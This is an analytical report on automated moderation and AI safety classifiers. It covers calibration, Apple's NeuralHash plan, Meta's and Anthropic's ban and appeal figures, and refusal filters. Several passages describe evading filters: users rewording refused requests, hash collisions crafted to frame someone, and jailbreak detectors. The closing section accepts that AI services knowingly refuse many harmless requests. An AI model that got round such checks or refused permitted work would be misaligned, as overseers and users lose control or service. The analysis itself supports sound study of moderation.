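An agency can reduce automation bias by not showing reviewers the score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that used this design. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than two radiologists alone. However, both radiologists must still read every mammogram, so the design doesn't reduce their workload as the other Swedish trial, which used one or two readers, did.

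Hiding the score also withholds useful information. OSAC says seeing a candidate's rank and score can improve an examiner's accuracy, and asks agencies to weigh this against the risk of bias. As a compromise, an agency can show the rank and score only after the examiner has recorded a first judgment, or show them to the first examiner but not the second. It can then look more closely at cases where the examiner's conclusion doesn't match the score, such as a "hit" with a low score or a "no hit" with a high one.

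Hiding the scores on a candidate list is not enough, because the order still reveals which candidate scored highest. Dror and Wertheim's examiners responded to the order, not the scores. The agency would also have to shuffle the list, which would take more of the examiners' time. If the true match is usually first among 15 candidates, an examiner who starts at the top often finds it with one comparison, whereas a shuffled list would require eight on average.

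Moderators face a similar difficulty if their queue contains only flagged accounts, because they know the classifier suspected every owner. A platform could mix in unflagged accounts so that moderators don't know which ones the classifier flagged. If half the queue were unflagged, a moderator would review only half as many flagged accounts in the same time.

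## Whether a classifier score can be trusted like a fingerprint score

Human review is slow, and reviewers often repeat the machine's mistakes, so a platform may prefer to let its classifier act alone on the highest scores. Fingerprint matching looks like a precedent, since software has settled most of the FBI's tenprint searches for years. But tenprint matching works without examiners because it largely meets five conditions:

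- The question, whether two sets of prints come from the same person, has a fact as its answer.
- Testers can measure false positives on millions of comparisons between people they know to be different.
- Several fingers give partly separate evidence, so a chance resemblance in one finger seldom extends to the rest.
- The inputs stay much the same from year to year.
- Few of the people searched can adapt their prints to the system.

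The number of these conditions a classifier meets depends on its task. The table compares three tasks. Platforms use the first, matching photos against a list of known images, for the same purpose as classification, although it is not strictly classification.

| Condition | Copy of a known image | Spam or payment fraud | Harassment or a dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | Yes, if the list is right | Usually for fraud, less often for spam | Often not |
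| Measurable false positives | Yes | Roughly, because some labels are wrong | Only against people's opinions |
| Partly separate evidence | Yes, if the images differ | Yes, if the signals come from different sources | Rarely |
| Stable inputs | Mostly | No | No |
| Few people can adapt | No, but copies leave less room for change | No | No |

### Questions with and without a factual answer

The software checks whether a picture is a copy of one on a list of illegal images, which is a question of fact. But whoever added the original to the list had to judge that it belonged there, and the software applies that judgment to every copy, even if it was a mistake.

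Whether a payment was fraudulent also has a factual answer, because the cardholder either authorised it or did not, though the bank may find out only weeks later. Spam is less clear, since one person may sign up for a newsletter that another considers junk.

Careful people disagree about how to judge harassment and dangerous requests. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether an AI system should allow, warn about, review or refuse requests and draft answers. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels and disagreed on the other 4,032, which is more than the 3,213 cases in which both chose to refuse.

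Annotators disagree most often on borderline cases. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a safe set but disagreed on 163 posts in a set that Bluesky had moderated. Most of their disagreements were about rude, intolerant or threatening content. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) selected prompts that a strong safety model had misclassified. Annotators' agreement on these was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

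AI annotators also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of language models and found that they gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples. Clearer rules may reduce this disagreement. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave two newer models the written policy behind each label, and their agreement on 150 items was 0.92. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake, and many users may still consider a precise rule wrong.

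Labels this uncertain cannot establish a false positive rate of 0.1%. NIST's examiners could settle most of the disputed fingerprint records by looking at the prints again, but reviewing a borderline insult again may add another opinion without settling the label.

### How many examples a test needs

If a test finds no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Showing that a false positive rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million known negatives.

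Matching tasks easily supply known negatives, because any two different people or pictures form a pair that should not match. Prints from 10,000 people give about 50 million such pairs. The pairs are not fully independent, but nobody has to label them one by one. Each message gives a classifier only one test case, and for harassment a person has to judge each case.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to measure the share of hateful tweets a classifier catches. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with three people judging each one, in the largest manual labelling effort in hate speech research. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a random sample of 30,000 tweets in one language would contain only about 87 hateful ones. An estimate of the share caught, based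 on so few, can be wrong by about ten percentage points in either direction.

No threshold gave both high precision and a high share of hate speech caught in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, caught much of the hate speech but with very low precision. The scores of the better specialised classifiers were still useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a moderator who read only those would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. But if software removed all the tweets in that top 3.2%, about 95% of the removals would be wrong.

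### Scores that look like probabilities

A platform that bans accounts above a probability of 0.996 needs to know that the probability is accurate. Researchers usually check this with the expected calibration error. They group decisions by the model's confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct decisions, and average the gaps. An error of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

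Hu tested six general-purpose language models, mostly small open ones from 2024, on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.126 and 0.368. Four dedicated safety models did better, with an average calibration error of 0.13 on data outside their known training data. But one of them missed 34.5% of the harmful items and another missed 50.2%.

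A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced the general models' calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a constant, which Hu fitted to labelled examples and which ranged from 2.7 to 9. A score of 99% has log-odds of ln(99) ≈ 4.6. Dividing this by 2.7 lowers the score to 85%, and dividing it by 9 lowers the score to 62%, so a 99% score can be much more reliable from one model than from another. The correction does not change the order of the cases, so it cannot help a model that ranks harmless messages above harmful ones.

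Some newer models do not output their internal probabilities. For GPT-5.4 mini, Hu could only prompt the model for a confidence rating from 1 to 10. In the six general models, such ratings were better calibrated than the internal probabilities, but a ten-point scale is too coarse for a threshold of 0.996.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that language models grading other models' answers were also overconfident, with confidence significantly higher than their accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) improved such judges' calibration with a small probe that reads the model's internal states, which requires access to the model itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. If moderation follows this pattern, the scores are least reliable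 in the cases people would dispute.

More accurate models are not always better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted the errors that safety models made with more than 90% confidence, which are the ones most likely to trigger an automatic action. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate classifiers in the test but made substantially more of these errors than the best-calibrated model.

A platform can set its threshold from measured error rates, as fingerprint agencies do, instead of relying on these probabilities. But that threshold is reliable only while new messages resemble those in the test.

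### New kinds of input

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. They set each threshold to give false alarms on 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector gave false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on which of four older language models it monitored. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts did better, so the curated set's size of only 200 prompts was not the cause. With a threshold set on a larger sample of real users' prompts, the detector gave false alarms on 3.2% to 5.4%.

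Even when messages look the same as before, a score can change its meaning if violations become more or less common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained when 20% of posts were unsafe and still in use when the share has risen to 35%. The correction is:

new odds = old odds × (new base rate odds ÷ old base rate odds)

A score of 0.5 should then become 0.68. A fall in the base rate is worse for innocent account owners. Suppose a platform trains a classifier on posts that users have reported, 20% of which break the rules, and then applies it to all posts, only 2% of which do. A post that scores 0.9 now has only a 42% probability of breaking the rules.

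This formula assumes that violations look the same as before. A new type of spam changes how strongly each feature indicates a violation, so the platform needs new labelled examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites a study in which 50 such examples restored most of the lost calibration. But 50 examples are too few to confirm that a score of 0.996 is accurate, because that score implies only one error in 250 cases.

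The default threshold can also be far from the best one on unfamiliar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets that were not used to train them. A threshold of 0.01, instead of the default 0.5, gave the best balance between precision and the share of attacks caught.

A second model can help find the first one's mistakes. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a safety filter's decision was right. They used three filters and 13 datasets, and tested each predictor on a dataset left out of its training. Even the best predictor had a calibration error of 0.206, but the predictors could rank decisions by reliability. If a platform accepted only the highest-ranked decisions and allowed 10% of them to be wrong, it could accept 24% to 36% of all decisions, depending on the filter. The ranking would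 help reviewers choose which cases to read first, but a 10% error rate is far too high for bans.

Fingerprint inputs also change, for instance when agencies adopt contactless scanners, but the ridges on a finger stay the same. In known-image matching, the listed pictures stay the same and only the copies vary. But the software cannot find a new abuse image until someone adds it to the list.

### When repeated evidence is one mistake

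A platform might ban an account only after several flags, which works well if the errors are independent. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and a ban requires three flags among ten messages. If the errors are independent, about 0.011% of innocent users get banned. But if the same 1% error rate comes from flagging every message by the 1% of users who write in a particular dialect, and no one else's, then 1% of innocent users get banned, almost 90 times as many.

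Tonneau and colleagues found errors that could easily repeat in this way. The classifiers confused hate speech with swearing that targeted no protected group, and with tweets that only quoted or mentioned hate speech. Someone who posts screenshots or quotations of the abuse they receive could collect dozens of flags from this one error.

Fraud detection can draw on more varied evidence. A stolen card, a device that has used many other cards and an unusual delivery address could each have an innocent explanation, but usually a different one. A second text classifier adds less protection if both learned from similar examples. Faulkner and colleagues found that their predictors shared some failures even though they used different methods.

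### People who can practise

A person who wants to defeat a fingerprint search has ten fingers and few chances to experiment, but a spammer can open many accounts, send a thousand versions of a message and keep using the ones that arrive. Someone whose request an AI system refuses can reword it and try again within seconds. The classifier therefore receives inputs that people have selected because they get past it.

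People can attack known-image matching too, by altering an illegal picture until it no longer matches. They can also cause false positives. Soon after Apple's matching software became public, researchers showed that they could alter a harmless picture to match an unrelated one. An attacker could send such pictures to someone to make that person look guilty. Fingerprint systems have no close equivalent, since nobody can change a stranger's fingerprints to match a wanted person's.

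### Apple's plan to match known images

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known child sexual abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Before each upload, the software would compute the photo's perceptual hash, a short code that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes or compresses the picture. It would then compare this code with those of known abuse images. Apple's version, NeuralHash, produces a 96-bit code.

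In a security review of the plan, Apple (2021) said it expected to start with a threshold of 30 matching photos per account. Below that number, the encryption would prevent Apple from even counting the matches. Above it, Apple would compare small copies of the matching photos with the list again, using a second, independent hash. A human reviewer would then look at the copies, and would close the account and report the owner only if the copies showed abuse.

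The review also explains how Apple chose the threshold. Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate. For someone with 10,000 photos, the expected number of false matches is then 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01. If errors are independent:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 1%

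chance of at least two ≈ 0.01² ÷ 2 = 0.005%

The chance of at least k false matches is roughly 0.01^k ÷ k!, so the chance of at least five is below one in a trillion, Apple's limit for wrongly flagging an account. Apple required 30 matches because it wanted the limit to hold even for a library larger than any customer had. By the same reasoning, 30 would be enough for a library of more than five million photos.

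The high threshold also allows for the error rate being underestimated. With 10,000 photos, the true rate could be over 500 times the rate Apple assumed before the chance of 30 independent false matches reached one in a trillion.

The threshold gives much less protection against errors that occur together. A perceptual hash is supposed to give similar pictures the same code. If someone takes 30 nearly identical photos of a scene that happens to have the same code as a listed image, all 30 might match. The account would then reach the threshold through one coincidence, with a chance of one in a million instead of one in a trillion. With 100 such series of photos, the chance would be about one in 10,000. A system can reduce this risk by counting how many different listed images an account matches, so that 30 matches to the same image count only once.

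Apple's tests also left doubts about the error rate. Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew nothing about the 100 million photos, and that NeuralHash might not work equally well on all kinds of images. Apple had separately tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found no false matches. But zero errors in 500,000 cases are compatible with a rate of up to six in a million, so the test was too small to confirm Apple's assumption for the type of picture most likely to cause false matches.

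Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, later showed that the type of image does matter. They found 12 pairs of different pictures with identical NeuralHash codes among 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, but none in an equally large set of pictures without people. Faces share so many features that some of the 96 bits carry little information, and the code distinguished faces only about as well as 31 random bits would. Apple reproduced the results.

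The face photographs form about 20.5 billion pairs, so roughly one pair in 1.7 billion matched by chance. That is close to the rate of the IDENT fingerprint system in 2004, and here too a longer list makes a false match more likely. If Apple's list contained 100,000 similar portraits, an innocent portrait would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of matching one, almost 60 times the rate Apple assumed. The real rate may be much lower, because celebrity portraits probably resemble each other more than family photos resemble abuse images. Even the higher rate would fit within the margin provided by the threshold of 30 if the errors were independent.

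NeuralHash also gave different codes to about 65% of the near-identical face photos. This makes 30 false matches from one scene less likely, but it means the software would miss many real copies. Apple intended to accept codes that were merely close, which would catch more copies and produce more false matches.

PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used alternative, has the same trade-off. At a strict threshold, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match among the faces, and the software missed 24.1% of the near-identical pictures. At a looser threshold, they found 32 false matches, and the software missed 17.8%. They traced the often-quoted false positive rate of one in 50 billion to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's co-developer, in which he does not explain how he arrived at it.

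Apple gave up the plan in December 2022, in a statement that Gizmodo reprinted. In a letter to a child safety group the following August, Apple (2023) wrote that it could not scan everyone's photos without endangering their security and privacy. It also feared that governments would want to use the tool to search for other material, such as political content. Apple mentioned innocent people wrongly caught by other companies' systems, but its main objections would apply even to software that never made a mistake.

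### How close a classifier can come

A supporter of the analogy can accept all these problems and still defend some automatic bans for harassment. A platform could limit them to a narrow category, set a very high threshold and require repeated evidence from different sources. Apple's calculation suggests that such a system could wrongly flag fewer people than many fingerprint systems do.

This argument works well for copies of things people have already judged. Once an analyst has confirmed that a web page steals passwords, software can recognise links to it with very few errors. An account that sends several such links to thousands of strangers is a plausible case for an immediate block, because the analyst has already made the difficult judgment. The platform then has to keep its list of confirmed material accurate. Apple planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child safety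 organisations in different jurisdictions, so one organisation's mistake would not have been enough to put an innocent picture on the list.

The category must also be one where context hardly matters. A match can show that someone posted a terrorist group's video, but not whether they posted it as propaganda or as part of a news report. Child sexual abuse images are unusual because an ordinary user has almost no legitimate reason to store them.

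A high threshold cannot make up for a vague category. Tonneau and colleagues found that precision stayed low even among the highest-scoring tweets. Annotators agreed more often about extreme hate speech, so a rule limited to explicit calls for violence would probably cause fewer errors than a higher threshold for "hate" in general. A platform would still have to test that rule on quotations, jokes and reports of threats, which can contain the same words as real calls for violence.

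## Account bans triggered by automated systems

Platforms already close accounts based on what software detects, even when enforcing rules that depend on context. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a useful example because it publishes error figures and the Oversight Board, which it set up to review its moderation, has examined some of its mistakes.

### From a flag to a ban

Software can flag an account for what its owner posts. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta keeps "banks" of hashes of pictures its reviewers have already judged and looks for copies. Depending on the bank, the software can delete a matching post, put a warning screen over it or leave it alone. Meta also uses classifiers to look for violations that are not in any bank, and users can report posts.

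An account's behaviour can also trigger a suspension. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the main account of No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump, on a day when it was holding thousands of events. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and could not post again until after 5 p.m., more than three hours after the suspension began. Meta's spokesman called the suspension an error and said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting can trigger automated systems. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) reports a more specific explanation from the company, that a tool linked to Anthropic's AI model Claude had read posts and hashtags about four times as fast as a person would. The system may have measured the speed correctly,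 but speed alone does not distinguish an attack from heavy legitimate use.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two ways a forbidden post can lead to a ban. For most violations, Meta removes the post and may give the account a strike. The first strike usually brings only a warning. With later strikes, the account loses features such as live video, and Meta disables it when it reaches a set number of strikes. Strikes expire after a year. For violations that Meta considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, a single post is enough for a ban, which the Board calls "one and done".

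Strikes protect people from isolated errors, any one of which would close an account under a "one and done" rule. Suppose someone who follows the rules makes 1,000 posts a year, and software wrongly removes one post in 1,000 and adds a strike each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least five strikes within a year is about 0.4%, and the chance of at least ten is roughly one in nine million.

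Users can't easily work out how close they are to a ban. The Board found that one of Meta's pages lists a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, while another lists it after ten. When Meta suspends an account, the owner should receive a notice and can appeal. If the appeal fails, the ban becomes permanent.

### Where Meta says a person decides

People are involved at several points. Reviewers choose the pictures for the banks, and in 2022 Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before a picture entered a bank for dangerous organisations. Internal experts also assess some accounts that staff have escalated as a safety risk. Most importantly, Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published in March, that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In an announcement the same month, Meta (2026) made the weaker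 commitment that people would "play a key role" in such decisions.

Many users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. More than 750 people and organisations sent the Board usable comments for its 2026 case, and some described refusals within moments. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not request another review. A refusal within moments is strong evidence that nobody reviewed the appeal, but a week's delay could mean either that a person reviewed it or that it sat in a queue.

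The Board objects to automated appeals because running the same inputs through the same process will give the same answer. It wants account owners to be able to explain themselves in writing, and it wants people to review borderline cases first, especially under "one and done" rules.

Human review doesn't guarantee the right decision. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes the case of "Ryan", a former teacher from London whom Instagram banned in May 2025 under its child sexual exploitation rules. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Instagram banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case.

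### One wrongly banked image

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest showing three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in a bank of content linked to criminal organisations. Only three people had seen the post, and nobody had reported it. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal but cited a different rule, against inciting violence. Meta later accepted that the cartoon broke neither rule and that a reviewer had added it to the bank by mistake.

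Meanwhile, the software had removed other copies of the picture. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times, but each successful appeal restored one post and left the picture in the bank that had caused the removal. The number of appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but when the Board raised the case a month later, Meta had still not removed the picture from the bank.

The Oversight Board overturned the cartoon's removal in September 2022. Meta restored the remaining posts and cancelled the strikes and feature limits that had come with them. A single reviewing mistake had therefore also moved people closer to losing their accounts, and someone who had posted the cartoon several times could have collected several strikes. The number of posts the software removed is not public because Meta barred the Board from disclosing it.

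Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022), describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of copies after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of all appeals, so that reviewers can look at the picture again. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt it. For some established banks, teams already removed items with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Under such a rule, Meta might have removed the cartoon from the bank after a handful of successful appeals instead of leaving it there through 210.

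The Board also asked Meta to publish how often each policy's banks contained pictures that broke no rule. Meta refused, saying that figures for individual banks could confuse people without more context, since a later step may correct an earlier error. But in the Colombian case, the later steps also failed.

### Meta's error figures

In the January 2025 video *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025), Meta's chief executive announced that the company would return to its roots in free expression. Meta had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. It was removing millions of items a day, so that rate would have meant hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day.

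According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals and raised the thresholds for automatic removal. The table shows the results Meta has reported since.

| Period | Meta's figure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Mistakes down by half since the fourth quarter of 2024 | US |
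| Second quarter of 2025 | Mistakes down by more than 75% since the changes began | US |
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% of removals correct on Facebook, more than 87% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| End of June 2026 | About 91% correct on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The second-quarter figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the third-quarter figure from its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the latest figure from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

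A 75% drop in mistakes may partly reflect fewer removals rather than better accuracy. If a platform cuts removals by 75% and the share that are wrong stays at 10%, the number of mistakes also falls by 75%. The worldwide precision of about 91% is only slightly better than the favourable end of the estimate for December 2024, and the comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same kinds of removal.

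Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. People had posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of every 100 billion is 100 million. Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

None of these figures is an error rate for bans. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel a sample of removed content, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. If 9% of removals are wrong, the share of wrongful bans could be much lower for accounts that needed many strikes, and higher or lower for "one and done" bans, depending on the rule. Meta refers readers to the reports it files for EU countries for data on account restrictions.

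Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the *Times* that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If staff were wrong in 10% of cases, for example, the new tools would be wrong in 8.7%. That improvement would be a reason to use the software for initial screening, but not to let it close accounts without human review.

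### People who lost accounts by mistake

By the summer of 2025, tens of thousands of people were complaining that Meta had banned them in error, and more than 500 had contacted the BBC. Meta acknowledged a problem with wrongful bans of Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. The complaints continued into 2026, and by July more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking for explanations and for human review of appeals.

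Complaints about account bans show that the appeal process misses errors. Meta frequently reversed bans when the BBC asked about them, including some it had upheld on appeal, but most account owners don't have a journalist to ask on their behalf. The complaints can't establish an error rate, because people who broke the rules may also complain and journalists pick striking cases.

Users lost more than the removed posts. Yassmine Boussihmed had spent five years building an Instagram following for her dress shop in Eindhoven, and lost clients when the account vanished. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access for 12 days to the private Facebook groups where patients exchange advice on treatment. Others lost photographs they had stored nowhere else.

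When a ban notice accuses someone of child sexual exploitation, it also threatens their reputation, and that accusation can do more harm than the ban. "Lucia", a 21-year-old from Texas who wants to work in juvenile justice, never learned which post had led to the accusation against her. She wondered whether the software had misclassified a picture of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops as one of children. Ryan feared that the police would come to his door.

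Some bans punish the wrong person for a real violation. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. A classifier could have identified the material correctly and the ban would still have been wrong, just as a correct fingerprint match can identify the wrong person if the record is misfiled. Raising the score threshold would not prevent this error. The platform would need to check for signs of a takeover, such as a new device or a changed password, before holding the owner responsible.

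Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that bans often hit queer and progressive accounts, and that critics suspect political bias and accuse Meta of censorship. A classifier that mistakes quoted insults for real ones could produce the same pattern without political intent, because people who are often insulted also often quote insults. Error rates for different groups of users would help settle the question.

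### The Board's first ruling on a permanent ban

In June 2026, the Board decided its first case about a permanent ban. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a target over the face of a female journalist. The Board agreed with Meta that these were credible threats and that closing the account was justified.

The ruling gives little support to automatic bans, because people made this decision. The account had almost enough strikes to be disabled automatically. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and even then it first removed a different post and missed the threats. The Board concluded that a person without such contacts would have had no recourse.

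The Board also criticised the lack of penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction blocked only live broadcasts, and the violations were in ordinary posts. The Board suggested suspending the ability to post, which is milder than a ban and does less harm if imposed by mistake.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered principles instead of formal recommendations. It said companies should publish the thresholds for each penalty, tell account owners which rule they broke and whether software made the decision, and report "one and done" bans separately from bans for accumulated strikes. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes Meta as welcoming the decision and promising an update after a review. The Board still has no power to hear appeals from the banned users who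 write to it.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

AI companies also ban users, usually for what they ask a model to do or for where they live. Anthropic publishes counts for each half-year. The table combines the latest counts, from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), with earlier ones from its *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a later edition.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals ÷ appeals | Reversals ÷ bans |
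|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals rose about 25-fold. The company may have made more mistakes, become better at finding them or grown more lenient. A single faulty rule could also explain much of the increase. The totals combine bans for misusing the model with bans for signing up from unsupported countries, so they don't show which kind of bans were mistaken.

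Anthropic may send a warning before a ban. For business customers who connect their own software to the model, warnings depend on how much violating activity the whole account produces. After a ban, the owner can log in to a restricted screen and fill in an appeal form. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that its Safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban. The same team designs the automated detection. These descriptions do not specify whether a person approves a ban before it takes effect or reads every appeal.

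Most of Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material come from matches with known images. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the US centre for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. The others concerned matters such as grooming. Human review before a ban matters more for images the classifier flags, because no analyst has already judged them.

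### What reversal figures can show

Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.37%. If each reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 0.37% of the bans were wrong. The true share is higher if any wrongly banned user didn't appeal or lost. Many people don't appeal, perhaps because they can open a new account, rarely used the old one or don't expect an answer.

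Dividing the reversals by the 398,000 appeals gives 10.6%. This usually overstates the error rate, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than spammers with many other accounts. If 10.6% of all bans were wrongful, that would be 1.2 million bans.

The true number depends on how many wrongly banned people appeal. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

wrongful bans = reversals ÷ share of wrongly banned people who appeal

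| Share of wrongly banned people who appeal | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.74% |
| 20% | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The 10.6% in the last row is based on the assumption that innocent people appeal no more often than everyone else. That seems unlikely, so the true rate is probably lower, but these figures aren't enough to narrow it down much further.

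Even 10.6% could be too low if reviewers reject many justified appeals. This happened on a small scale with the Colombian cartoon, where users won 98% of their appeals although the picture broke no rule and all of the removals were wrong. Undecided appeals also lower the figure. Anthropic warns that its replies are taking longer than usual, and if a quarter of the 398,000 appeals had been undecided at the end of June, the success rate among the rest would have been 14%.

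The number of bans can mislead as well, because a company can lower its ratio of reversals to bans by catching more spam, without helping the people it wrongly bans. If 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to spammers who created them in bulk and never appealed, the 42,000 reversals would all come from the other 1.4 million accounts, and at least 3% of those bans would have been wrong.

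Reversal figures are more useful for detecting faults than for measuring the error rate. If appeals against bans based on one rule or one picture suddenly start to succeed, something has probably gone wrong with that rule or picture, whatever the true error rate is. To measure that rate, a company has to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

### When an automatic ban is worth its mistakes

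Some bans have to be automatic because there are too many for people to review. Meta (2026) reports that it acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or about 138 a second. At one minute per account, checking them would have taken around 35,000 people working full time. Most of those accounts presumably had little history. A real person who is wrongly blocked while signing up loses some time, but the owner of a ten-year-old account may lose an income and a decade of photographs. A platform should therefore require much stronger evidence to close an old account than to block a new one.

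Speed is another good argument for automated action. The threats against the journalist stayed online because nobody reviewed them promptly, and software that hid them at once would have protected her better. Matching against banks of known images also spares reviewers from looking at the same abuse repeatedly. But neither benefit requires a permanent ban. Hiding a post or freezing an account stops the harm just as quickly, and a person can then decide whether to ban the account without looking at every copy of a known image.

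Human review takes much less labor if reviewers read only the appeals. At five minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would occupy about 32 full-time reviewers for half a year, compared with more than 900 for all 11.4 million bans. A company can have people review appeals even when it has too few staff to check every ban in advance, but this helps only users who know they can appeal and manage to do so.

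Companies can also reduce the harm from a wrongful ban. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. Meta, by contrast, notified Hanson that it would permanently delete all her information. If a platform deletes the data before a person has considered the appeal, the user may lose their messages and photographs even if the appeal succeeds.

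## Refusals and blocked answers triggered by classifiers

A wrongful ban can put someone out of business, but a wrongful refusal usually delays the user by only a few seconds, because they can rephrase the question, ask another AI system or look up the answer elsewhere. AI companies can therefore set a much lower threshold for refusing a request than for closing an account, and they knowingly refuse many harmless requests to stop a few dangerous ones.

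People can't make these decisions one by one. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and its filter selects 5.5% of them for a closer check, the rate Anthropic measured for one of its filters. At one minute each, reading those 55 million requests would take about 115,000 people working eight-hour days. Reading only the 0.05% that the filter finally refuses would take about 1,000 people, but most of their decisions would come long after the user had given up waiting. Human review is realistic for samples of refusals, accounts with repeated flags and applications for wider access.

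### How a request passes through a filter

Current filters work in stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's AI model, traces this approach to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in pictures. In their method, a first test that needed little computation rejected most of the negative examples, and only the doubtful ones went through the heavier computation.

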